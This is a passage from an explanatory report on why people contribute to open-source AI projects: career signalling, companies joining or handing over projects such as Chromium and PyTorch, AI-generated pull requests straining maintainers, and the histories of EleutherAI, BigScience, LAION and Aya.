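Lefrere and colleagues cite some direct evidence of resentment from Bui and others, who found that active members of Western programming communities objected to AI companies using their unpaid work without consent. Members of Chinese communities complained more about bugs and wrong answers. But people who complain may keep contributing, as they may at Hugging Face.

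AI also reduces the work of contributing. Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, studied projects whose developers used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in 2021 and 2022. The number of developers contributing code rose by 3.4% and total code contributions by 5.9%, although it took 8% longer to discuss and accept a change. If Copilot let the retiring engineer finish his four-hour job in three, the value of the time he gives up would fall from $200 to $150, and he would keep contributing despite his $40 loss of enjoyment and esteem. But the developers who most resented Copilot presumably refused to use it, so the study can't show how they reacted.

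Gans (2024) uses a mathematical model in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* to argue that contributors may respond to AI by taking on harder work. If an AI trained on their past answers can handle the easy questions, people have more reason to provide what it can't, and overall quality rises. Contributors in the model want the shared resource to be good, so people who mind who profits from it might behave differently.

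### Working for the next job

The student in the table kept contributing because the company's success improved her career prospects. The best test of how much such prospects matter is Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck's study of about 22,900 GitHub users who moved to a new place between 2015 and 2021, roughly a third of whom also changed jobs. Moving disrupts anyone's hobbies, so they compared people who moved for a job with people who moved for other reasons. The job movers were about 12% more active in open source while they were looking for work.

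The comparison separates career motives from enjoyment fairly well, because there is no obvious reason for programming to become more fun just before a new job. The researchers estimate that this kind of signalling accounts for about 5% of all open-source activity if people change jobs every three years. This modest share fits the weak correlation that Omidmand and Nosratabadi found between career motives and effort. But the estimate includes only the extra work people do while looking for a job, so it leaves out people who contribute steadily for years to build a reputation.

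Job seekers also favoured programming languages that pay well. Other users starred and copied job seekers' projects less often, which suggests that those projects were less useful. A project that loses the retiring engineer and gains two job-seeking students might therefore get more code but less of what its users need.

*A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023) describes interviews in which employers called GitHub activity more reliable than a list of skills, but checked only what they could verify quickly. In AI, that probably favours someone who releases a model with a high download count over someone who spends a month removing errors from a dataset. Contributors also don't have equal access to recognition. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites studies in which maintainers accepted pull requests at different rates depending on the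 author's apparent gender and country.

Many contributors think the work has helped their careers. In *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey* (2017), 30% of about 2,000 respondents said their involvement in open source had been very important in getting their current job, and another 22% called it somewhat important. People whose careers had benefited may have been more willing to answer. An early study of Apache by Hann and colleagues found that contributors with higher ranks earned 13% to 27% more, though good programmers would tend to get both higher ranks and higher salaries.

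*Informational Hold-Up, Disclosure Policy, and Career Concerns* (Blatter and Niedermayer, 2008) uses a theoretical model to show that a talented programmer may prefer a lower-paid open-source job at first, because other companies can bid for her once they have seen her work. By the same reasoning, an AI company that lets its researchers publish code and models can hire some of them for less.

### Do high salaries attract contributors or remove them?

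Some contributors to open AI have gone on to good jobs at AI companies. The French student who discovered llama.cpp in his final year now works on it at Hugging Face. Leo Gao, a founder of EleutherAI, led its work on the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and later became a researcher at OpenAI.

Stories like these could attract many newcomers. If a job at an AI laboratory pays $200,000 a year more than the alternatives and lasts three years, even a one in a thousand chance of getting it is worth $600, three times the cost of the student's four hours. A one in a hundred thousand chance is worth $6. High pay therefore attracts mainly people who are already good, or who overestimate how good they are.

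Hiring by laboratories can also remove the people a project most needs. If the top tenth of contributors write 72% of the code, as in Lerner and Tirole's figures, they write about 23 times as much per person as the rest. When a laboratory hires one of them and she stops contributing, the project needs about 23 ordinary newcomers to replace her code. Somebody also has to review the newcomers' code, which may have been her job.

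No study has measured the balance between the two effects for AI. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck found no extra open-source activity among people about to join big technology companies, which are usually among the best payers. This is some evidence that high salaries there didn't attract much extra work, perhaps because such companies rely on their own interviews and tests. But the data end in 2021, before the boom in AI hiring.

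How much a project loses when its contributors are hired depends mostly on who hires them. Hugging Face, Red Hat and Inferact need llama.cpp or vLLM to work well, so they pay contributors to work on them full-time. A laboratory that keeps its models private has less reason to let a new employee keep improving a public dataset or training a competing open model. High pay is therefore probably good for inference engines, which many rich companies use, and worse for volunteer groups that make models and data, because the companies that offer their best people the most money are often their competitors.

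## What happens to outside contributions when companies join a project or give up control of it?

A project can lose volunteers after a company arrives and still receive more outside help than before, if enough other people join. Studies that follow individuals, such as Unsplash's photographers, can't show whether this happens, so researchers have counted the changes that whole projects receive from everyone except the company.

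### When a company joins

*Open at the Core* (Haese and Peukert, 2025) studied 13,740 open-source AI projects on GitHub. It used the author's email address on each commit (a recorded change to the code) to tell company employees from everyone else. Projects that a company had contributed to in their first month were classed as company projects, and the rest as community projects. A new company "entered" a project when someone with its email address made a first commit.

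They estimate that outside commits, those from neither the original owners nor the new company, then rose by about 77% in community projects and 95% in company projects. These percentages apply to the monthly count plus one, because the researchers added one to every count to include months with no commits. A community project that used to get two outside commits a month would now get a little over four. The original owners also committed more, by 34% and 39% on the same measure. Activity was still higher a year later.

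But companies may choose to join projects that are already growing quickly. Suppose an image-editing tool becomes popular in March, and in April an Adobe engineer and twenty students all send in fixes. Outside commits would rise just as the company joined, though the students would have come anyway. The observed rise came suddenly, in the month after the company's first commit. That makes steady growth a less likely explanation, but a burst of popularity could have attracted the company and the outside contributors at the same time. It could also explain the owners' extra work.

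The study's definitions are also loose. It counts a company as having joined a project even if the company's only contribution is one employee's spelling correction. It also counts employees of the second and third companies to join as outsiders, so some of the extra outside work may be paid. The study gives good reason to doubt that people usually leave a project when a company joins, but it is much weaker evidence that companies attract volunteers.

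### Microsoft adopts Google's browser code

Haese and Peukert also examined in detail the large case of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. In December 2018, Microsoft (2018) announced that it would rebuild its Edge browser on Chromium, partly so that websites would work better in Edge. The announcement surprised other developers, so they are unlikely to have changed their plans in advance.

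Microsoft went from contributing nothing to contributing heavily. Between the announcement and the new Edge's release in January 2020, daily commits by people outside Google and Microsoft rose about 30% more than Google's did. After the release, the difference was only 1%, so much of the extra outside help seems to have been a response to the launch. But Haese and Peukert separated outsiders by email address and found that individuals stayed more active after the release, while company employees cut back.

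Some of the new outside contributors had already worked on Microsoft's other open-source projects, so they apparently followed Microsoft to Chromium. This helps Chromium but may hurt the projects they would otherwise have worked on.

Many earlier contributors did leave. Of the 1,571 people who had worked on Chromium but not on the rival browser engines in the year before the announcement, 494 (nearly a third) contributed to neither Chromium nor its rivals over the next three years. Contributors to large projects regularly come and go, and the figures don't show how many would have stopped anyway. Only six moved entirely to the engines behind Firefox and Safari, where someone who objected to Microsoft could have gone.

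Money had a clearer effect on people who look for security faults. In August 2019, Microsoft began paying rewards for faults found in the new Edge. After the browser's release, the number of people credited with reporting faults in Edge rose by 271% relative to Firefox and Safari. Fixes to the code Edge shares with other Chromium browsers protect their users too.

### Meta hands over PyTorch

In 2017, Meta released PyTorch, the library most AI researchers use. Meta has written more than 70% of its commits. In September 2022, Meta transferred PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation within the non-profit Linux Foundation. The foundation's first governing board had members from Meta, AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022).

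Only control of PyTorch changed. Its licence stayed the same, so anyone could use it as before. This let Yue and Nagle (2025) study the effect of control separately in *Igniting Innovation*, which followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, but the foundation had no say in the study.

The table shows the chance, calculated from Yue and Nagle's estimates, that a contributor from each group made at least one commit in a given month. The middle column covers the months when Meta was privately discussing the transfer with a few other companies.

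| Group | Before April 2022 | April to September 2022 | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| Chipmakers | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Other companies | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| People with no known company | 4% | 4% | 4% |

After the transfer, chipmakers became about twice as active, while other companies hardly changed. For all outside companies together, the probability of being active rose from about 11% to 15%. Yue and Nagle call this an increase of about 25% because they divide the difference by the later figure, but relative to the earlier figure it is about 35%. The combined increase could be due to chance, but the chipmakers' increase is statistically clear.

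Yue and Nagle explain the difference by what each kind of company stood to lose. Suppose a chipmaker can spend $5 million making PyTorch run well on its chips and expects to earn $5.5 million from the extra sales. A one in five chance that Meta will drop support for those chips cuts the expected return to $4.4 million, so the work isn't worth doing. If a shared board lowers that chance to one in twenty, the expected return is about $5.2 million and the chipmaker goes ahead. Economists call the chipmaker's worry a hold-up problem. A bank that fixes a bug in PyTorch risks much less, because it can keep using the corrected code whoever is in charge.

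The release of ChatGPT two months after the transfer might also explain the result, because it made AI chips far more valuable and could have led chipmakers to do more work on AI software in general. Yue and Nagle therefore looked at TensorFlow, a similar library that Google continued to control, and found that chipmakers' activity did not rise relative to that of other companies. This comparison is the best evidence that the change of control mattered.

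The transfer made no noticeable difference to contributors with no known company. This group includes volunteers, university researchers and some employees who use personal email addresses, and most of them commit once and leave. A volunteer who fixes a bug for fun doesn't have $5 million at stake, so it makes sense that a new board would matter little to her. Contributing also changed less than the announcement might suggest, because the same maintainers kept making technical decisions, and as late as July 2024 only Meta employees could carry out the final step of adding a change to PyTorch.

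Meta became more active before the transfer and then fell back to about its earlier level. Several of its experienced maintainers left the project just before the announcement. Yue and Nagle don't claim to know whether giving up control led Meta to do less, or whether Meta gave up control because it already planned to do less.

Either way, the size of Meta's share explains why PyTorch gained so little overall. If a company writes 70% of the code and cuts its work by a fifth, everyone else has to write nearly 50% more to make up the difference. PyTorch ended up with only slightly more active contributors than before.

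### Rivals in the same code

Many of the outside contributors who sustain PyTorch work for competing companies. In *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2025) calls this mix of cooperation and competition "open source co-opetition" and studies it in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers.

The company that hosts such a project can gain a lot from rivals' work. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) cites Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, publicly crediting outside developers with innovations that improved PyTorch. The other companies gain influence. According to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), members of the PyTorch Foundation's board vote on its strategy and get early access to new features.

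Yue and Nagle's data suggest that rivals contributing to the same project often work separately more than they collaborate. Nvidia, Intel and AMD sell competing chips, and all three contributed to both PyTorch and TensorFlow. Google made 1,614 commits to PyTorch, the main competitor to its own TensorFlow, but nearly all of them helped PyTorch run on Google's chips.

This may be one reason why companies don't simply push volunteers aside. Few volunteers would adapt PyTorch to a new Intel processor, so an Intel engineer who does it takes little work away from them. But a count of outside commits rises just as much when Intel supports its own processor as when a volunteer fixes a bug that annoys thousands of users.

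### When companies do harm

Other research is less encouraging. In *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) review 92 papers and warn that a company may dominate a project for its own benefit, or abandon it when its business strategy changes. Companies write more than 90% of the code in each release of OpenStack, a system for running cloud services, so the project would be in serious trouble if several of them lost interest. Earlier studies that Haese and Peukert review found that companies have more trouble than non-profits getting a community to take part in their projects.

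A company can also change a project's licence, as the company behind Elasticsearch, a popular search engine, did in 2021. The community split and others had to build their own versions, as Haese and Peukert recount on the website ProMarket.

These harms don't necessarily contradict the increases that Haese and Peukert found on GitHub. A company that sends its first commit to someone else's project has no power over it, so the maintainers can reject its changes and volunteers who dislike the company can ignore it. Elasticsearch's new licence came from the project's owner, so contributors couldn't ignore it. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish between projects where a community makes the decisions and projects where one company does.

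However, outside commits rose after a new company joined an AI project, whether or not the project had a company from the start, and rose slightly more if it did. One company's control evidently doesn't stop outsiders from contributing. That control probably matters most to contributors whose work would lose its value if the owner made a decision they didn't like, as the chipmakers' response to the PyTorch transfer suggests. A foundation may reassure these contributors less if one company employs most of the people who settle disputes, as Inferact does at vLLM.

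How much the new company contributes probably matters too. Microsoft wrote a lot of code for Chromium, and Haese and Peukert think a company's arrival helps when it makes real contributions. Suppose instead that a company sells a product based on a volunteer's library and only sends her its customers' complaints. She has more work and no more help, and her unpaid work now earns money for the company. If the company assigned an engineer to answer the complaints, she might be better off than before it arrived.

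There is also a danger when one company does most of the work. Outsiders may stop learning how the main parts of the code work, because the company's employees always get to problems first. The project then looks healthy until the company leaves. To fully replace a company with Meta's share of PyTorch, outsiders would need to write more than three times as much code as before.

Nobody has tested these conditions separately, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile the findings. Timing could also explain some of the disagreement. Haese and Peukert followed AI projects for a year after a company joined, but a company might change a licence or withdraw its engineers much later.

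### More code, less accepted from newcomers

All these studies treat a commit as a sign that somebody has put in some work. AI coding tools have made that a poor assumption, because a person can now ask an AI agent to find a fault, write a fix and submit it without understanding the program.

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, examined pull requests in 294 popular projects. They used activity in 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025 as if nothing had changed, then compared the forecast with the actual numbers. The projects received about 520 more pull requests a week than forecast, an increase of 6.8%, or about 27,000 more over the year.

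Maintainers accepted a share of pull requests that was about 1% lower than forecast. The gap was far larger for people who contributed to a project only once. Maintainers accepted about 41% of their pull requests, compared with a forecast of about half.

| | Pull requests | Share accepted | Number accepted (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.8% higher | 1.1% lower | About 6% higher |
| One-time contributors | 5.8% higher | 18.2% lower | About 13% lower |

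These projects accepted more changes in total but fewer from one-time contributors. A researcher who counted only the total number of accepted changes would conclude that participation was growing, and would miss that newcomers were finding it harder to get changes accepted.

Afroz and colleagues didn't identify AI-written code, so they can't tell how many of the extra pull requests came from AI, and anything else that changed in 2025 could have contributed. They found no comparable jump when they ran the same test on 2024, which makes ordinary growth a less likely explanation.

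One-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, and repeat contributors sent the rest. Kibana, a data-display program made by the company behind Elasticsearch, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase of 181 equals more than a third of the excess across all 294 projects. Many of Kibana's developers are presumably employees, who may be getting more done with AI.

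Maintainers complain mostly about low-quality work from outsiders. Afroz and colleagues read online discussions in which volunteers and mentors described invented screenshots, fixes for problems that didn't exist, and changes that broke the program. Several of them blamed the job market, because people want a busy GitHub profile to show employers. Career signalling encouraged good work when contributions were hard to fake, but now that a plausible one takes minutes, it encourages people to send as many as they can.

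cURL, a program that countless other programs use to transfer data, shows what this costs. It used to pay people who reported security faults, and about one report in six was valid. By 2025 the figure had fallen to between one in twenty and one in thirty. If a maintainer needs half an hour to check a report, finding one real fault used to take three hours and now takes ten to fifteen. cURL stopped paying for reports in January 2026.

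When maintainers can't tell who understood the code, they also find it harder to teach beginners. A beginner's mistakes used to show what she had misunderstood, and a patient maintainer could teach her. One mentor told a mailing list that mentoring now felt like "free work for robots". If maintainers stop teaching beginners, they will have fewer experienced volunteers to help them in a few years.

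### Projects that no longer want outside code

Most of the 229 open-source developers Afroz and colleagues surveyed favoured defences that take little effort. About 73% said their projects were likely to tighten automatic tests, and 71% would close suspicious pull requests without reviewing them. Only 34% were likely to bring in more people to help sort submissions, which takes time from volunteers who are already short of it.

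Some projects have gone further and stopped accepting code from the public. Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, describe five that restrict who may write code while their own maintainers make heavy use of AI:

| Project | Who may contribute code | What others can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | People whom OpenAI invites | Report and analyse problems |
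| Ladybird, a web browser | The maintainers | Report faults, test, join technical discussions |
| Swamp | The internal development team | Report problems and say what they need |
| Symfony Language Tools | The maintainers | Report problems and explain them |
| Ghostty, a terminal program | People for whom a maintainer has vouched | Report problems, join discussions, ask for someone to vouch |

These maintainers, who are not necessarily hostile to AI or to outsiders, have found that writing a change themselves can be quicker than checking someone else's. Suppose a maintainer needs an hour to review a stranger's fix and accepts half of the fixes she reviews. She then spends two hours reviewing for each fix she accepts. If an AI agent can write the same fix from a good description of the problem, and she can check its work in forty minutes, the description is more useful to her than the stranger's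 code.

GitHub has made it easier for projects to restrict outside contributions. In February 2026 it began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators, and it later added limits on how many pull requests other people could submit. It cited the growth of AI-assisted pull requests as a reason.

Closed projects still appear to be rare. Robles and German's *You can contribute if you* (2026) cites earlier research that found a policy on AI contributions in only 118 of 1,000 leading GitHub projects, and many of those policies were vague. Most projects with a policy don't refuse outside code altogether. The five examples come from a collection of 209 projects with AI policies and can't show how quickly the practice is spreading.

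This arrangement benefits OpenAI, which still gets free bug reports from Codex users while its own staff decide what to build. Contributors lose more, because a bug report can take hours of careful work but is weaker evidence of programming skill to an employer than a difficult piece of code. The person who wrote the report may also get little credit once someone else fixes the bug. A student looking for her first job would therefore have less reason to help, while a retiring engineer might be glad to explain a problem and let an AI agent write the code.

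Users also lose a way to get features that the maintainers don't care about. Someone who needs a browser to support a rare script can write the code herself, and a maintainer might accept it because the work is already done. If the project is closed to outside contributions, she can only request the feature or maintain her own fork.

Commit counts would not reflect much of this. If a project closes its pull requests, its outside commits fall to almost nothing, even if hundreds of people still report bugs and test new versions. Outside commits to an open project may also double without anyone new joining, if one outsider sets an AI agent to work on it. To tell whether a community is growing, researchers would need to measure how many newcomers return, how many people can approve changes, and how much reviewing each approver has to do.

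Robles and German are most worried about who will replace today's maintainers. In an ordinary open-source project, a stranger can send a small fix, then a larger one, and eventually earn the right to approve other people's changes. Ghostty still allows a version of this, but a newcomer must first persuade a maintainer to vouch for her, and people tend to vouch for others like themselves. At Ladybird and Swamp, outsiders can't start by sending code. AI agents may let a few maintainers keep such a project going for years without recruiting anyone, so the shortage of successors could go unnoticed until a maintainer leaves.

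## What became of the volunteer groups that trained models?

EleutherAI, the best-known volunteer group to train large language models, lost most of its leaders within two years of its founding. BigScience and LAION, which also worked at the scale of a company lab, either ended or handed the most profitable part of their work to others. Aya, SpeakLeash and Masakhane took on narrower projects, mainly in languages that AI companies had neglected.

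### EleutherAI's borrowed chips

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and let only selected researchers use it. That July, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on Discord, a chat service, for people who wanted to build an open equivalent. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). The group later recalled that they didn't expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had nothing better to do (EleutherAI, 2021).

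Companies supplied the computing power. Leahy already had free use of Google's AI chips through a research programme. In January 2021 CoreWeave, then a small cloud company, promised enough GPUs to train a model the size of GPT-3. Neither side paid the other, but the volunteers agreed to thank CoreWeave "very loudly" and to publish the weights, along with work on making the model cheaper to run, which they had meant to do anyway.

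The group published the Pile, its 800-gigabyte collection of training text, on New Year's Day 2021. It also trained two small models called GPT-Neo but left them on its hard drives for months because nobody thought people would want them. After it released them in March, people downloaded them more than 100,000 times by July. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, came out in June and did about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022 and was for a time the largest open language model.

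GPT-NeoX-20B was trained on about 400 billion tokens, so the earlier cost formula implies it needed roughly $210,000 of A100 time at $2 an hour. A full-sized copy of GPT-3 would have needed six or seven times as much. The volunteers wrote code that could handle a model of that size but never trained one.

A worldwide GPU shortage delayed the 20-billion-parameter run for months. The volunteers, who had day jobs, then had to look after it in their spare time. They had set aside too little disk space for the copies of the model saved during training, so they had to move the files by hand before the disk filled up. They forgot more than once, and the run crashed. Phang and colleagues, who were members themselves, describe a similar but more general problem, in which people joined a project with enthusiasm, then drifted away, delivered their part late or never delivered it.

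Other people benefited a lot from this work. Meta and Microsoft both trained models on the Pile. A week before the volunteers published GPT-NeoX-20B's weights, they directed the public to a new commercial service that was already running the model. The service belonged to CoreWeave and Anlatan, a start-up whose story-writing product already used EleutherAI's models. Some outsiders also published ideas from the public chat without crediting anyone, which Phang and colleagues considered an acceptable drawback of working in the open.

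The volunteers gained as well. One engineer said that friends he made at EleutherAI had helped him find his first stable job.

### Why the volunteers left

EleutherAI recalled in its second retrospective that after GPT-NeoX-20B, the server was so quiet that members sometimes wondered whether the group was over. Leahy and Black had founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that launched in March 2022 and soon had 18 full-time staff. Gao went to OpenAI, as did Ben Wang, one of GPT-J's main developers. Stability AI, a London start-up, hired most of the people who worked on image generation. Another member, Louis Castricato, founded CarperAI, a laboratory that grew to 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers. Each departure made further departures more likely, because people wanted to be where the work was happening.

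Leahy had concluded that people won't do boring work unless they are paid. Stella Biderman, who took over from him, said EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills for free.

Adding Biderman's point to the earlier calculation for the student shows why a group that trains its volunteers well makes them harder to keep. Her time is worth $50 an hour when she joins. Two years later she knows how to train large models, and a laboratory would pay her $300,000 a year, or about $150 an hour. The four hours of work that used to cost her $200 now cost $600, so she needs three times as much enjoyment, esteem and career benefit to keep volunteering. But the career benefit has probably shrunk, since employers already know what she can do.

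EleutherAI's retrospectives describe people leaving for better jobs, not in protest at what others had earned from the Pile. But its leaders and staff wrote these accounts, and they may not have known if a volunteer stopped logging in out of resentment toward CoreWeave or Meta.

In early 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit research institute. It said in the announcement that most contributors could not sustain advanced research on top of a forty-hour job, and that more than twenty regular contributors were now working full-time on research. Leahy and Black stepped down as leaders, though Leahy joined the board. According to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*, the institute's backers included Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave and Nat Friedman, who also backed llama.cpp's founder.

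The institute also stopped trying to build the largest open model. EleutherAI counted five public models larger than GPT-NeoX-20B by the end of 2022, the biggest of them the size of GPT-3. The volunteers had started training models because researchers had no access to any, and by then other organisations were releasing them.

### The $100 million offer

Biderman could have had the money to compete if EleutherAI had given up its non-profit status. One of Silicon Valley's best-known venture capitalists promised to raise $100 million on that condition, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). EleutherAI's annual budget was under $3 million. At $2 an hour, $100 million would rent 50 million GPU-hours, several hundred times the formula's estimate for GPT-NeoX-20B.

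She declined, telling the Chronicle that there need to be experts in the technology who have no financial interest in its commercial success. Foundations still ask her how they can be sure that EleutherAI won't "pull an OpenAI", which also began as a non-profit.

EleutherAI has also lost staff to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which paid them three or four times as much. Even if EleutherAI spent a $3 million budget entirely on 15 people, it could pay each of them no more than $200,000 a year, which is a good salary in most professions but not at those companies.

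### Fifteen staff and a dozen volunteers

EleutherAI now lists 15 full- and part-time staff and "a dozen or so" regular volunteers and outside collaborators. In 2025, the Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote of hundreds of volunteer researchers, which presumably includes people who help occasionally. Of the three people who took charge in 2023, only Biderman appears on EleutherAI's *Staff* page. Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI.

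The institute maintains tools and data that other researchers need, such as the Evaluation Harness, the GPT-NeoX training library and the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text. The original Pile had included nearly 200,000 pirated books, and a Danish anti-piracy group got a website to take the books down in 2023. EleutherAI also studies how models learn and how to make open-weight models safer. Goldman's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) describes one such study, done with the British government's AI Security Institute, of whether developers can stop a model from helping to build biological weapons by leaving the relevant information out of its training text. This kind of research requires control over the training text, but not the largest model.

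Companies now make some of the contributions that volunteers might once have made. A start-up called SynthLabs gave the training library a feature it had built for its own use, and Intel and AMD have adapted the library to their chips. Two volunteers added support for models that, like Marin's, use only some of their weights for each token. But EleutherAI's representative told Linåker and colleagues that such work is a huge effort for anyone who doesn't benefit from it.

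The role of beginners in EleutherAI has also changed. Phang and colleagues reported in 2022 that people with little background in computer science had become core contributors, or even led projects, within weeks. EleutherAI still lets anyone join its Discord server, but it now asks people who want to learn about AI research to mainly watch.

Beginners can also apply to a summer programme, which EleutherAI first ran in August 2025 without a budget. The organisers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. They accepted 142 people for 12 projects, and 99 were still active at the end. The projects led to at least four papers at conference workshops, and most of the participants who worked on them had never published before. Several later credited the programme with helping their careers.

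Unpaid AI research evidently still attracts many people. But a beginner gains far more from a month working on a first paper with an experienced mentor than from a month monitoring disk space. The programme is therefore good evidence that volunteers will do research that teaches them something, but hardly any evidence that they would keep a long training run going.

### BigScience finishes on schedule

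BigScience built a model the size of GPT-3, as EleutherAI had planned to do. The project began when an administrator of Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, invited Hugging Face to test it under heavy load. Hugging Face turned the invitation into a year and a half of research with more than 1,000 volunteers from 66 countries. They produced ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in many languages (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, *BigScience*, 2022), and used it to train BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters.

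Training BLOOM took about 1.1 million A100 GPU-hours, worth about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. French taxpayers paid for it, and BigScience's organisers lobbied the government to buy more GPUs for the project.

Hugging Face may have spent more than that on labour. Between 12 and 45 people worked on BigScience full-time, and most of the company's employees took part in some way. If the full-time team averaged 25 people at $100,000 a year each, eighteen months of their work would have cost $3.75 million. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief science officer had the final say.

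The volunteers mattered most where the work needed more knowledge than a small team would have had. Speakers of many languages helped choose the training text, and researchers from different fields studied the data and the model. The organisers first invited 200 to 300 people, then opened the project to anyone and wrote personal invitations to experts in regions they had missed. But *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) lists only 35 major contributors, followed by longer lists for particular tasks. As in older open-source projects, a small minority seems to have done much of the central work.

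EleutherAI's representative, who had seen BigScience's decision-making at first hand, told Linåker and colleagues that governing by committee took a lot of work and time and was a poor way to run a research project. BigCode, a successor to BigScience that makes models for writing programs, had more direction from the start and fewer experimental working groups.

BLOOM soon became outdated. Its developers trained it on 366 billion tokens, about two per weight, compared with more than 200 per weight for the Swiss national model. Researchers learned soon afterwards that a smaller model trained on more text usually gives better results for the same money. Anyone can still download BLOOM, although its licence forbids some harmful uses. A few developers added languages to it after the project ended.

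What people learned from building the model stayed useful for longer than the model itself. BigScience published its training log, and a developer at Ai2 told Linåker and colleagues that it was valuable to read hundreds of pages about everything that can go wrong. Hugging Face used the experience to improve its platform and its libraries for handling data and running models.

Contributors also took code and techniques to new employers. Three of BLOOM's 35 major contributors, Teven Le Scao, Lucile Saulnier and Thomas Wang, were working at the French start-up Mistral when it released its first model in 2023. Another, Matthias Gallé, was at Cohere by the end of 2022. EleutherAI gained people too, because Biderman met several of its later contributors at BigScience.

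Mistral and Cohere therefore got engineers with rare experience that the French state and Hugging Face had paid for. That isn't necessarily a loss to the public, since Mistral gave away the weights of its first model and volunteers in Poland built on it. But most of the thousand volunteers had done work less likely to lead to such a job, like checking text in their own language.

### Who made Stable Diffusion?

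LAION, a German non-profit run largely by volunteers, is best known for lists of captioned pictures. To make a list, LAION runs a program that collects images with descriptions from a public archive of web pages. The program uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well words match a picture, to discard poor matches. LAION publishes the remaining descriptions with links to the images, not the images themselves.

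This work suits volunteers far better than pre-training does, because each computer can process its own batch of pages without waiting for the others. Volunteers ran the program on scattered machines for LAION's first large dataset. LAION-5B, released in March 2022, had 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions. But LAION worked less publicly than EleutherAI. Phang and colleagues noted that it did much of its research on a second, private Discord server.

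The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION's data. Researchers at a university in Munich and the start-up Runway had developed the method, and Stability AI paid for the computing. Training took about 150,000 A100 GPU-hours, and Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, put the cost at $600,000. The weights came out in August 2022, and millions of people were soon making pictures with them.

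In October Stability raised $101 million at a reported valuation of $1 billion. It had paid for the chips and given the model its name, so many people thought it had invented Stable Diffusion. The dispute over this became public within days of the funding announcement, when Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face and Stability asked the site to remove it, saying its intellectual property had been leaked. Runway answered that its researchers had helped create the model, and Stability withdrew the request.

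The argument over credit was hard to settle because the model had needed LAION, the Munich researchers and Stability. Without LAION's data the researchers would have had much less to train on, and without Stability's chips they could have trained only a smaller version. Investors bought shares in Stability because it was the company offering them, and they didn't have to decide who deserved the credit. At vLLM, by contrast, the company's founders had also written much of the original code.

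The researchers who created the model eventually did better from their skills than from the model itself. Stability hired several of them but spent far more than it earned. Robin Rombach, the lead author of the original research, left with some of his colleagues in March 2024, and Mostaque resigned the same month. New investors rescued the company. Rombach's group founded Black Forest Labs, which also makes image models and gives some of them away. Investors valued it at $3.25 billion in December 2025.

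LAION received donations and computing time from Stability. Biderman told the Senate forum that it also shared a grant on the US government's largest supercomputer with EleutherAI and the Canadian institute Mila. But LAION had no claim to the model comparable to Runway's, and a volunteer who had filtered web addresses was in an even weaker position.

In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. A photographer also sued LAION for copying one of his pictures, and a Hamburg court ruled in LAION's favour in 2024. Getty Images and a group of artists sued Stability too, but a company with investors can afford lawyers more easily than a volunteer association can.

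Stability hired people from EleutherAI, but its overall effect on the group was mixed. Katherine Crowson, an EleutherAI member, had helped invent an earlier way to make pictures from text, and Mostaque said her work had inspired Stability. The company let the people it hired publish their work openly, but image research gradually moved away from the public server where newcomers could have joined in. In the second half of 2022, Stability provided what EleutherAI called critical support for its recovery.

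### Groups that took on less

Aya's volunteers wrote and corrected examples to train a model, including questions about local history, literature and recipes that a translation from English would have missed. Contributors ranged from assistant professors in London to high-school students in India. Cohere's non-profit arm set the deadlines and often held the same meeting four times for different time zones. Many volunteers knew from experience that AI models did not support their languages, which gave them a reason to take part that a laboratory salary would not replace.

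The Aya project did not have to pre-train a new model. Its first model started from mT5, which Google had already trained on about 100 languages, and later ones started from Cohere's own Command model. The volunteers' data and the first model have permissive licences, so any company, including Cohere, can use them. The later models are free only for non-commercial use, and Cohere kept the right to sell them. Contributors got models that work better in their languages. Cohere's staff also built a website where people can keep adding data.

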